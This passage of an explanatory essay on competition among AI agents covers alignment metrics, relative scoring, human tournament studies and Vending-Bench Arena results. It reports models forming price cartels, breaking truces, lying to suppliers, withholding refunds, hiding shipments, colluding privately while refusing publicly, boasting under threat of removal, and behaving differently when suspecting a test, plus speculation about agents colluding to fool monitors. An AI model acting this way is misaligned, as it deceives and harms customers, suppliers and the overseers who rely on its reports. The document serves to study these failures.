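Each car scores higher on the autobahn, whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 5 in total instead of the 10 they could have had.

Fixing only one of the failures might not be enough. If the cars cooperated to maximise their own total score, they would take different roads, and the passengers would get 6 or 10 depending on which car took which road. If each car instead adopted its passenger's payoffs, there would be two equilibria, which would also give the passengers 6 or 10.

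To measure alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put all the payoffs on a common scale. In this example, they subtract the midpoint of each player's range and divide by the largest distance from it. If $\hat v_i$ is the rescaled payoff of principal $i$, and $v_i$ that of its agent, their individual alignment is

$$IA_i = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\max_s |\hat v_i(s)-v_i(s)|,$$

where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes. This is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Passenger 1's favourite outcome is to have the beachfront road to themselves, which scores 1 on the common scale. The same outcome scores −1/3 for car 1. That gap of 4/3 is the largest, so their alignment is 1/3. Car 2 is much closer to its passenger, with an alignment of 5/6.

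Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with the group's average preferences. The largest gap between each car's preferences and the average is 2/3, so their collective alignment is 1/3. Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but Sourbut and colleagues measure distance differently in their main results, which would give different numbers.

Agents can have low collective alignment without harming each other. Suppose two agents do unrelated jobs, and each can do its own job well or badly. By the calculation used for the cars, their collective alignment is 0, the same as for opponents in a zero-sum game. Yet each does best by doing its own job well, which has no effect on the other. The score is low because it measures how similar the agents' preferences are, but harm depends on whether one agent's choices affect another.

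### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem limits how far the principals can fall short of their best possible average payoff, $\hat w_*$. If they actually get $\hat w$, then

$$\hat w_*-\hat w \le \underbrace{\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-IA_i)}_{\text{misaligned agents}} + r^*\Big[\underbrace{(w_0-w_\epsilon)}_{\text{mistakes}}+\underbrace{(1-CC)(w_*-w_0)}_{\text{failure to cooperate}}\Big]+R.$$

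Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\hat m_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, and $K$ is a constant. The terms in square brackets concern the agents' own average score, where $w_*$ is the best possible score, $w_0$ is the score in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst possible score if the agents respond to each other imperfectly. $CC$ is the agents' collective capability, the share of the gap between $w_0$ and $w_*$ that they recover. If the three messaging agents made no mistakes and raised their total from 27 to 33, out of a possible 36, their collective capability would be 2/3.

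The number $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals', and $R$ measures the mismatch that remains when one conversion rate doesn't fit everyone. The shop has the same problem when it adds dollars to clicks. Even if each agent matches its own principal's preferences and they all cooperate perfectly, they may not maximise the principals' total if they give the principals the wrong weights. For example, passenger 1's payoffs range over 2 points and passenger 2's over 6, but both cars' scores range over 6, so adding the cars' scores gives passenger 1 too much weight.

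Even with perfect control, the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma can leave the principals with almost nothing. Almost perfect collective alignment doesn't prevent this either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it also gets a small bonus, and the other player pays a small penalty. When there are many numbers to choose from, the bonus is tiny compared with the payoffs, so the players want nearly the same thing. Yet each gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number allowed. A small conflict of interest can therefore cause a large loss, at least for agents that follow this reasoning to its conclusion.

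Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied the four factors (alignment and capability, for individuals and for the group) one at a time, holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each factor rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordinating is easy in such small games. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited data. But random games may be nothing like real systems, and the model gives every agent its own principal, so it doesn't quite fit a shop that runs all three agents.

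### Two agents revising one solution

Agents can also conflict when they take turns changing the same thing, such as a shared document. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses two agents that alternately revise one list of numbers. Each agent has a fixed target and moves the list part of the way towards that target on its turn. The agents don't bargain or plan ahead.

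Suppose two agents take turns editing a product description. One aims for 100 words and the other for 200, and each moves the length a tenth of the way to its target. The description eventually alternates between about 147 and 153 words, with each agent undoing the other's last edit.

With small steps, the length settles near a weighted average of the targets. If the targets are $w$ and $u$, and the agents correct errors with strengths $a$ and $b$, it settles near

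$$x = \frac{aw+bu}{a+b}.$$

If the 200-word agent corrects the length three times as strongly as the other agent, the description ends up at about 175 words. In the full model, the examples in each agent's prompt determine how strongly it corrects each feature of the solution, so the solution might end up close to one agent's target on some features and close to the other agent's on others. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, the final errors grew as the angle between the agents' targets widened.

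When the editing agents take small steps, they settle at the point that minimises the sum of the two errors they are trying to reduce, so stalled progress doesn't necessarily mean they could do better. Some error is unavoidable because no description can have both 100 and 200 words. The agents do waste effort, since they keep making changes after reaching the compromise. The three messaging agents, by contrast, could all improve their scores by sending less.

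One agent can also win outright. If the 200-word agent brings the description to 200 words on every turn, the other agent never reaches 100. Cosentino and colleagues show how an agent that knows the other's prompt and target can do this in the full model.

An agent that adapts its target can help instead. If it sees the other agent shorten the description from 150 words to 145, and knows that this is a tenth of the distance to the other agent's target, it can work out that the target is 100 words and cut the description straight to that length.

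This analysis is weak evidence about how language models behave. Most of its simulations used very simple networks trained to take steps of this kind. Cosentino and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to test whether one agent could win outright, and the results matched their predictions. But the prompt gave the model all the numbers and the formula for its next step, and a separate program applied the result. This test shows that GPT-5-mini can do the calculation, but not that it would edit a document this way. Cosentino and colleagues write that their results don't directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended reasoning, writing or code. A real editing agent might notice that its changes kept being reversed and ask the operator how long the description should be.

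## Which design choices turn cooperation into competition?

The three messaging agents conflict because they share a customer and each ignores the harm its messages do to the others. The way an operator scores its agents can make such a conflict much worse or create one where none existed.

### Scoring agents against each other

Suppose the shop decides to reward agents for doing better than their colleagues. Each agent's score becomes the value of its own messages minus the average value of the other two agents' messages. If agent $i$ sends $n_i$ messages and the other two send $M$ between them, its own messages are worth $n_i(12-N)$ and the others average $M(12-N)/2$. Its new score is

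$$r_i = (12-N)\left(n_i-\frac{M}{2}\right).$$

This is highest when $n_i = 6 - M/4$. If all three agents send the same number $n$, then $M=2n$ and $n = 6 - n/2$, which gives $n=4$. The customer receives 12 messages, each worth $12-12=0$.

| Messages sent | Value of each message | Value to each agent | First agent's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 3, 4, 4 | −1 |
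| 5, 4, 4 | −1 | −5, −4, −4 | −1 |

If the first agent cuts back to 3 messages, every message becomes worth something again. But the agent then scores only 3 points while each rival scores 4, so it falls behind. Under individual scores, an agent ignored the harm it did to others, whereas a relative score rewards it for that harm.

Even a mild comparison substantially reduces the total value. If the shop subtracts only a fraction $k$ of the other agents' average, each agent sends $12/(4-k)$ messages. With $k=0$, they send 3 each and produce a total value of 27, as before, but with $k=0.5$, they send about 3.4 each and the total falls to 17.6. A prize for the top scorer alone also leads to 4 messages each. As long as messages are worth something, whoever sends the most scores highest, so each agent tries to send slightly more than the others.

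A relative score gives agents a motive to harm each other, but it does no damage if they can't affect each other. If each agent has its own customer, for example, no agent can change the others' average, so subtracting that average from its score leaves its best choice at 6 messages.

### What relative pay does to people

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes an experiment that separated the motive to sabotage rivals from the opportunity to do so. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Some earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output in their group, as judged by a supervisor. In a third version, pay and the bonus depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven rivals, so a student could gain by undercounting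 a rival's envelopes or marking down their quality. A postal worker later counted and graded everything independently.

The bonus alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student, although the statistical evidence was borderline. When rivals could distort the results, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below its level without any bonus. The postal worker's count shows that actual output fell, as well as reported output. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall to how students expected to be treated. Only 60% of those in the third version thought that others would report their output correctly, and students who expected unfair treatment worked less. Rivals did underreport each other's work, reporting about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes per student than the postal worker did.

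Competition also changed how students rated each other when they had nothing to gain. When only the supervisor's assessment counted, students still marked their rivals down by almost one envelope. Students without a bonus to compete for were slightly generous.

Larger prizes seem to strengthen both effects. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory experiment, effort and sabotage both rose with the gap between the winner's and losers' pay. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2006) found that football teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, but scored no more goals overall. Drago and Garvey (1998) surveyed Australian manufacturing workers and found that those with stronger incentives to win promotion put less effort into helping colleagues.

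Workers on relative pay can also do the opposite and hold back together. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied a fruit farm that paid workers according to how their picking speed compared with the average in the same field that day. Anyone who picked faster raised the average and so reduced everyone else's pay. When the farm switched to a piece rate, the average worker became at least 50% more productive. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that under relative pay, workers had taken some account of the harm that fast picking did to others, especially when they worked beside friends, but only where they could see each other work. This cooperation was a form of collusion because it came at the farm's expense.

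The same scheme can produce either result because it gives the group and the individual opposite incentives. The pickers couldn't all be faster than average, so as a group they gained nothing by working harder and could save effort by slowing down. But each picker could earn more by speeding up while the others held back. Holding back together is therefore hard to sustain unless people can notice when someone speeds up, and respond. The pickers worked side by side for many days, while the students had a single half-hour session and on average knew only one or two of the others in the room.

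The message model gives the same two possibilities when sending messages takes effort. Suppose each message takes 1 point from its sender, but this deduction is left out when the agents are compared with each other. If the agents act separately, each sends about 3.7 messages, and the messages are worth a total of 11 to the shop instead of the possible 36. If they could make a binding agreement, they would do best to send none. Their relative scores would still be zero and they would avoid the deductions, but the shop would get no value.

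AI agents don't get tired, but an operator can give them a similar reason to limit their effort by charging them for tokens. They might then hold back as the pickers did, especially if they met repeatedly and could see each other's work. This is speculation, and the pickers also had friendships to protect.

### Crediting only the last agent to act

When several agents contribute to a result, the operator must decide how to divide the credit. The simplest rule gives it all to whichever agent took the last step. For example, the engagement agent may show a customer a kettle, and the profit agent may send a discount an hour later. If the shop credits the sale to the profit agent alone, the engagement agent gains nothing by finding products that people will buy.

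In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) tested different ways of dividing credit in Overcooked, a cooking game often used in research on cooperation. A counter separated two simulated chefs, and one had to pass onions across it for the other to cook. Each delivery of a three-onion soup earned 20 points, which the chefs always split equally. Finished soups are rare early in training, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot.

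They then changed who received the intermediate rewards but kept the total the same. In one version, putting an onion in the pot earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. In the other, the cook got all 6. They made a similar change to a simpler, handwritten set of rewards. The table gives the average points from deliveries per game.

| Intermediate rewards | Shared by both chefs | Only for the chef who acts |
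|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Revised by a language model | about 68 | 0.4 |

Sixty-six points is about three soups per game, while 0.4 points is one soup in every fifty games. With the revised rewards, useful onions reaching the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game when the supplier lost its share.

The supplier still received half the points for every finished soup, so it would have scored more in the long run by passing onions, but it never learned this. These agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, and without intermediate rewards they scored zero. A supplier without a share of the credit had little early sign that passing onions was useful. An agent built on a language model could read the rules and might pass the onions anyway.

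The result therefore applies more directly to training than to agents that are already capable. It also depends on the training method. Urgun and Gungor trained each chef on its own reward. If both chefs had learned from the team's total, the way the researchers divided the points would have made no difference. Each comparison used only five training runs, although the score fell in every one.

### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

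The cooking game's built-in rewards had a second flaw. They gave agents 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even though only a three-onion soup was worth anything when delivered. Agents trained on these rewards learned to start cooking too early. In 150 test games they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of those contained a single onion.

In a single development run, penalising bad soups stopped the worthless deliveries, but the agents delivered no good soups either. The score rose to about 111 only after the language model revising the rewards also gave the supplier a share of the credit for useful onions and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early.

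Kerr (1975) described the human version of this problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope for good teaching but mainly reward research. In another of his examples, coaches praise teamwork, but a college basketball player who passes instead of shooting will have weaker scoring statistics and is less likely to get a professional contract. Kerr thought visibility was part of the explanation, because baskets are easier to count than the help that made them possible.

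Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a stronger incentive can make this worse. A worker with several tasks must divide their time and attention between them. If the employer increases the reward for one task, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others, even if the rewards for those tasks stay the same.

For example, suppose the engagement agent has ten hours of computing a day and spends $x$ hours on its own recommendations and $10-x$ hours answering other agents' questions about customers. The shop needs both, and its benefit is $x(10-x)$. The best split is five hours on each, for a benefit of 25. If the agent is scored only on its recommendations, it spends all ten hours on them, and the benefit is 0. Halving the reward for recommendations wouldn't help, because the agent would still get nothing for answering questions.

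Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important part of a job, it may be best to pay a fixed wage, but only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without performance incentives. Language models may meet that condition better than many employees do, since the models usually attempt whatever the prompt asks. The economists also suggest dividing tasks by whether the employer can measure them, so that one worker has only measurable tasks and strong incentives, while another does the remaining tasks for a fixed wage.

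Measures of an agent's work in a group often leave out helping the other agents. That fits the result from Yadav and colleagues' revenue game, where a small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output. Agents that aren't scored on helping first neglect it, and they begin to compete when the scored work uses up something the other agents need, such as the customer's attention.

### Making survival depend on beating others

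An operator can raise the stakes further by threatening to remove agents that lose. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Hunger Game Debate* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models worked on the same task over several rounds, and each could see all the earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the models read in their prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the losing agent would "be removed from the platform".

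Another language model then rated every answer for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. These ratings made up an over-competition score. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on factual questions and, for open-ended tasks, checked the factual claims in each answer against web searches.

| Task | Accuracy or factuality: ordinary debate | Accuracy or factuality: under threat | Over-competition: ordinary debate | Over-competition: under threat |
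|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The threat of removal did the most harm on tasks without a single correct answer, perhaps because boasting is more likely to succeed there. Some of the fall in factuality may come from the boasts themselves, which are hard to verify. The prompt also introduced the threat and the zero-sum rule together, so the experiment can't show whether the threat has any effect beyond that of competition alone.

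When a judge commented on the quality of each proposal, over-competition on the essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71 and factuality rose from 0.26 to 0.36, even though the threat remained. But accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative answers that a difficult search requires. Having the agents vote for the worst proposal reduced over-competition in the debate but moved some of it into the voting. As the rounds went on, agents increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves.

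*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* argues that debaters who compete send misleading messages to win, while debaters pushed towards consensus drop useful disagreements too early.

Agents can also face a threat to their survival without having to beat anyone. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, built on small models, a limited supply of energy. Generating each token used energy, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions. When an agent ran out, it shut down until another agent donated some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Agents that correctly answered the same question split the reward.

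Agents looking after their own energy rarely sabotaged each other. In one experiment they could spoil a question for everyone else by giving up 10 energy and their turn for that round, but they did so only four times in total. They also cooperated when it benefited them. Each round began with agents recommending actions to each other, and when Hansen and colleagues removed this stage, clashes over the same question rose from about 13 per run to 21. But the recommendations were sometimes self-serving. Agents with individual goals more often advised several others to choose the same question, which would have split the reward.

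The shared goal also caused problems. Agents with individual goals never donated energy in the main experiment. With the shared goal, they donated mostly to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. One small model spent 29% of its turns on donations and shut down in two of the five runs, though it had never shut down when maximising its own energy. The two large models earned less than half the energy they used, so much of the donated energy was wasted. The shared goal didn't help the agents judge which of them were worth keeping active. With only five runs per setting, these patterns are tentative.

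Competition between groups may go along with more cooperation inside them. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the first version, every agent played every other and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, agents belonged to teams but played everyone, including teammates, and aimed for the highest personal and team scores. The table shows how often agents cooperated in each version.

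| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi4, most of the increase in the third version came from matches between teammates. The payoffs help explain this. If two teammates cooperate, each gets 3 points, so the team gets 6. The team gets 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if neither cooperates. An agent that cares about the team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does.

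Tonini and Galke didn't test a team score without a rival team, so the shared score may have produced the cooperation by itself. Phi4 cooperated less when it played only against the rival team than when there were no teams. Cogito didn't follow the pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

Competing against a rival team may not be enough to keep agents cooperating if they have other goals. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* tested this with Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to outwit the villagers. The researchers gave some agents individual goals that could conflict with their team's, and those agents often achieved their individual goals.

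### Training agents on relative performance

In the experiments with language models, the competitive goals came from a prompt. Training could have more lasting effects, because it changes the model itself.

Relative scores are already common in training, in a form that gives a model no way to harm a competitor. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, which has a model attempt the same problem several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the group's average. Because the attempts run separately, the model can't improve one attempt's score by spoiling another, just as the messaging agents can't hurt each other if they have separate customers. If the attempts shared a codebase or a message board, they could affect each other's results, and the same comparison would reward sabotage.

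Anderson expects that if developers trained several agents on a joint task and rewarded each for its apparent contribution, the agents would face pressure to free-ride, exaggerate their own contributions and hide useful work so that others couldn't take credit for it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see each other's code changes might learn to make their own changes hard to understand. Developers have publicly described training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, but not the setup Anderson considers.

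The envelope experiment gives the forecast some indirect support, since students misreported each other's work when they could gain by it. Anderson also points to Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, as an early sign of how competitive training might encourage exploitative strategies. He doubts that adding another model to monitor for bad behaviour would solve the problem. He argues that if claiming undeserved credit still earned higher rewards, agents would be under pressure to do it more subtly, or to collude to hide it from the monitor.

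## What happens when each agent is rewarded for profit?

Researchers have learned much about profit-driven agents from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest run by the testing company Andon Labs. The company has repeated it through 2026 as new models came out. Anderson sees the contest as an early sign of where competitive training might lead.

The arena grew out of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a single agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after a deal, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent reads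 in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends.

The arena puts several of these agents at the same location, where each runs its own machine. They may email each other, trade goods and cooperate, but each has its own score. They know that their rivals are AIs, although human names hide which model runs which machine, according to TechFeed. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so a machine that cuts its prices gains sales mainly by taking them from the others. Customers benefit from this strong externality, which a cartel would remove.

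### Earning the most or beating the others

The outcome depends on whether agents try to earn as much as they can or to earn more than their rivals. In the message model, the first goal led to 3 messages each, while the second led to 4 each and destroyed all the value. Accounts differ on which goal the arena sets. Andon Labs describes the scoring as individual, and its solo prompt sets the goal of maximising profit and the bank balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the arena's mission as making more money than the other models.

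Agents in the arena have kept price agreements, and have also proposed them and then undercut the others, so their conduct doesn't settle whether they care about their balance or their rank. If three machines raise their prices together, all three balances can grow without any agent moving ahead. An agent that cared only about its rank would therefore gain little from a cartel that everyone respected, and might do best to propose one and then undercut it. An agent that cared about its balance might keep its word, at least while the others kept theirs.

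### The first cartels

In the arena, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, Futurism reported. Andon Labs, quoted by Inc., called the model "highly motivated to win" and found that it both colluded with other players and deceived them. It also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In the solo test, it ended with an average of about $8,017 over five runs, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Opus 4.7, and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, behaved similarly.

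According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. It still fixed prices, though less often, and showed no sign of their deception or power-seeking. In one case it considered whether other agents could report it for colluding, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they dropped below the agreed prices. When it turned down unethical actions, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

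In the arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It charged well above its competitors' price for a Coke and would not lower the price even when sales stopped. It also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels in an earlier round, so its refusals here may not reflect a fixed trait.

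Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Part of it may arise because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

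Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so anyone reading only its emails would have thought it was behaving well.

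None of this made Fable 5 rich. It finished behind both of its rivals in the arena.

### The July price floor

In July, Andon Labs ran six games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In one price-fixing attempt, when all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

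Each agent has a short-term incentive to undercut the others. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and the three agents share the sales equally. At $2.15, each agent earns 65 cents on each of ten bottles, or $6.50. If one agent drops its price by a cent and every customer switches to it, it earns 64 cents on each of 30 bottles, or $19.20, while the other two earn nothing. The others can drop to $2.13 the next day, and the price may then fall most of the way back to $1.50. A price floor therefore lasts only if each agent expects the others to notice and punish a cut.

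Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, breaking 11 truces over the six games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic. The count partly reflects how many deals each agent made, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals, including one to divide up the products.

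Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across all six games. Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game, and still won. If Opus 5 faced similar complaints, ignoring them added only around $108 to a final balance of roughly $7,000.

Several news reports confused the results of the arena with those of the solo test. Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 over five solo runs, but TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present that figure as the outcome of competitive play. This mistake makes Opus 5 look like the winner of the arena, where it came second. The table lists the two results separately for models that have both.

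| Model | Solo test: average balance | Arena: average balance | Arena games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 4 |

Every model ended with 12% to 37% less money in the arena than when it ran a machine alone, as expected when models compete for the same customers. The ranking also changed. Opus 5 comfortably beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the solo test but fell behind it when they competed directly. Kimi K3 finished the July round far behind both, with about $3,200.

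### Fewer cartels, more lies

The last three models in the table took part in the September round. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each model and four arena games among the three. GPT-6 Sol won three of the arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs found no collusion by the other two models either.

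All three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price.

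GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Many of these lies came from solo runs, so an agent can start deceiving people for profit without any rivals, whereas a cartel requires at least one other agent. The two kinds of misconduct can therefore have different causes, and Opus 5.5 engaged in only one of them.

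Being honest didn't always mean making less money. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest solo average among these models, at $15,515. It costs $810 per simulated year to run, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, but stays about $380 ahead after those costs are deducted.

### The instruction and the missing referee

The instruction to pursue profit may make misconduct attractive, since an agent scored only on its bank balance has no incentive to pay a refund or tell a supplier the truth. But it can't explain why Opus 5 joined cartels in every game while Opus 5.5, given the same goal, joined none. Andon Labs could test how much the wording contributes by running the same models with a prompt that also forbids lying and price-fixing.

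Weak enforcement is another possible cause. Agents in the July round could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon," and nothing further happened. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens.

Opus 4.8's reasoning also fits this explanation. It declined one price rise because colluding was "probably against the rules", but went ahead with another after deciding that nothing in the rules marked it as unfair. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do.

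These passages come from individual runs, and a model's stated reasons may not be why it acted as it did. Weak enforcement also doesn't make collusion inevitable, since Opus 5.5 kept refusing. Running the arena with management sometimes fining cheaters would provide better evidence.

The misconduct seems to be worse when agents compete. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it was more pronounced in the arena than in the solo test, and attributes this to competition combined with the ability to communicate and little oversight. But the arena changes all of these at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The arena also offers more ways to misbehave, because an agent on its own has nobody to collude with or betray.

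### Did business training cause it?

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on standing up to hostile agents, such as suppliers who try to cheat. It found that this training contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and then left the training out of Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

The change in behaviour supports this account up to a point. Andon Labs found deception in Opus 4.7 and none in Opus 4.8. The new model was also worse at negotiating and avoiding scams, which the missing training should have taught it. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's own assessment of the model, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the same omission made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. He thinks that making a model honest by keeping it ignorant of dishonest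 tactics has serious drawbacks.

Anderson goes further, writing that the bad behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs' results support this for lying to suppliers and exploiting rivals, but not for price-fixing. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, both in the arena and in a third of the other business simulations. So the training may have caused the deception, while the profit goal and the chance to email a rival may have been enough for collusion.

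Even the part about deception relies on comparing two models that differ in many ways. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, has linked the fall in Opus 4.8's earnings to the missing training, but nobody has isolated the cause, according to notes on his talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Some of the fall came from how much Opus 4.8 reasoned. At its maximum reasoning effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its context window more often and had to compress its memory of earlier events. With less reasoning it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

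Among the later models, Opus 5 colluded in every game, while Opus 5.5 lied without colluding. If one piece of training had produced both kinds of misconduct, they should have appeared and disappeared together. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which come from other companies, also lied to suppliers, so Anthropic's training can't be the only cause of such lying. A convincing test would be to train two copies of one model, identical except for the business component, and enter both in the arena.

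Anthropic's own tests gave little warning of how Opus 5 would behave in the arena. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated the same day as the July round, calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. Both findings could be correct, because a model could faithfully serve the person instructing it and still treat everyone else badly. The audit covers matters such as whether a model misleads its users or helps them do harm, whereas the victims in the arena were mostly suppliers, rivals and simulated customers.

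### Do the models treat it as a game?

The models often know that they're in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, considered skipping a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that is why the models misbehave, they might not do so in a real shop, just as people can bluff at poker without becoming liars elsewhere.

Retail Systems reports that one of Andon Labs' founders has questioned this comparison, because a person playing a video game reliably knows where the game ends, and it is less clear that a model does. An agent that mistook real customers for simulated ones could justify cheating them in the same way.

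Suspecting a test can also make an agent more careful, or worse at its job. The Chinese-language report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo test when it ran it in November. The model recalled reading in the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

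Good conduct in the arena is therefore as hard to interpret as bad conduct. Opus 5.5 may have rejected collusion because it objects to price-fixing or because it expected someone to be checking.

### Businesses with real money

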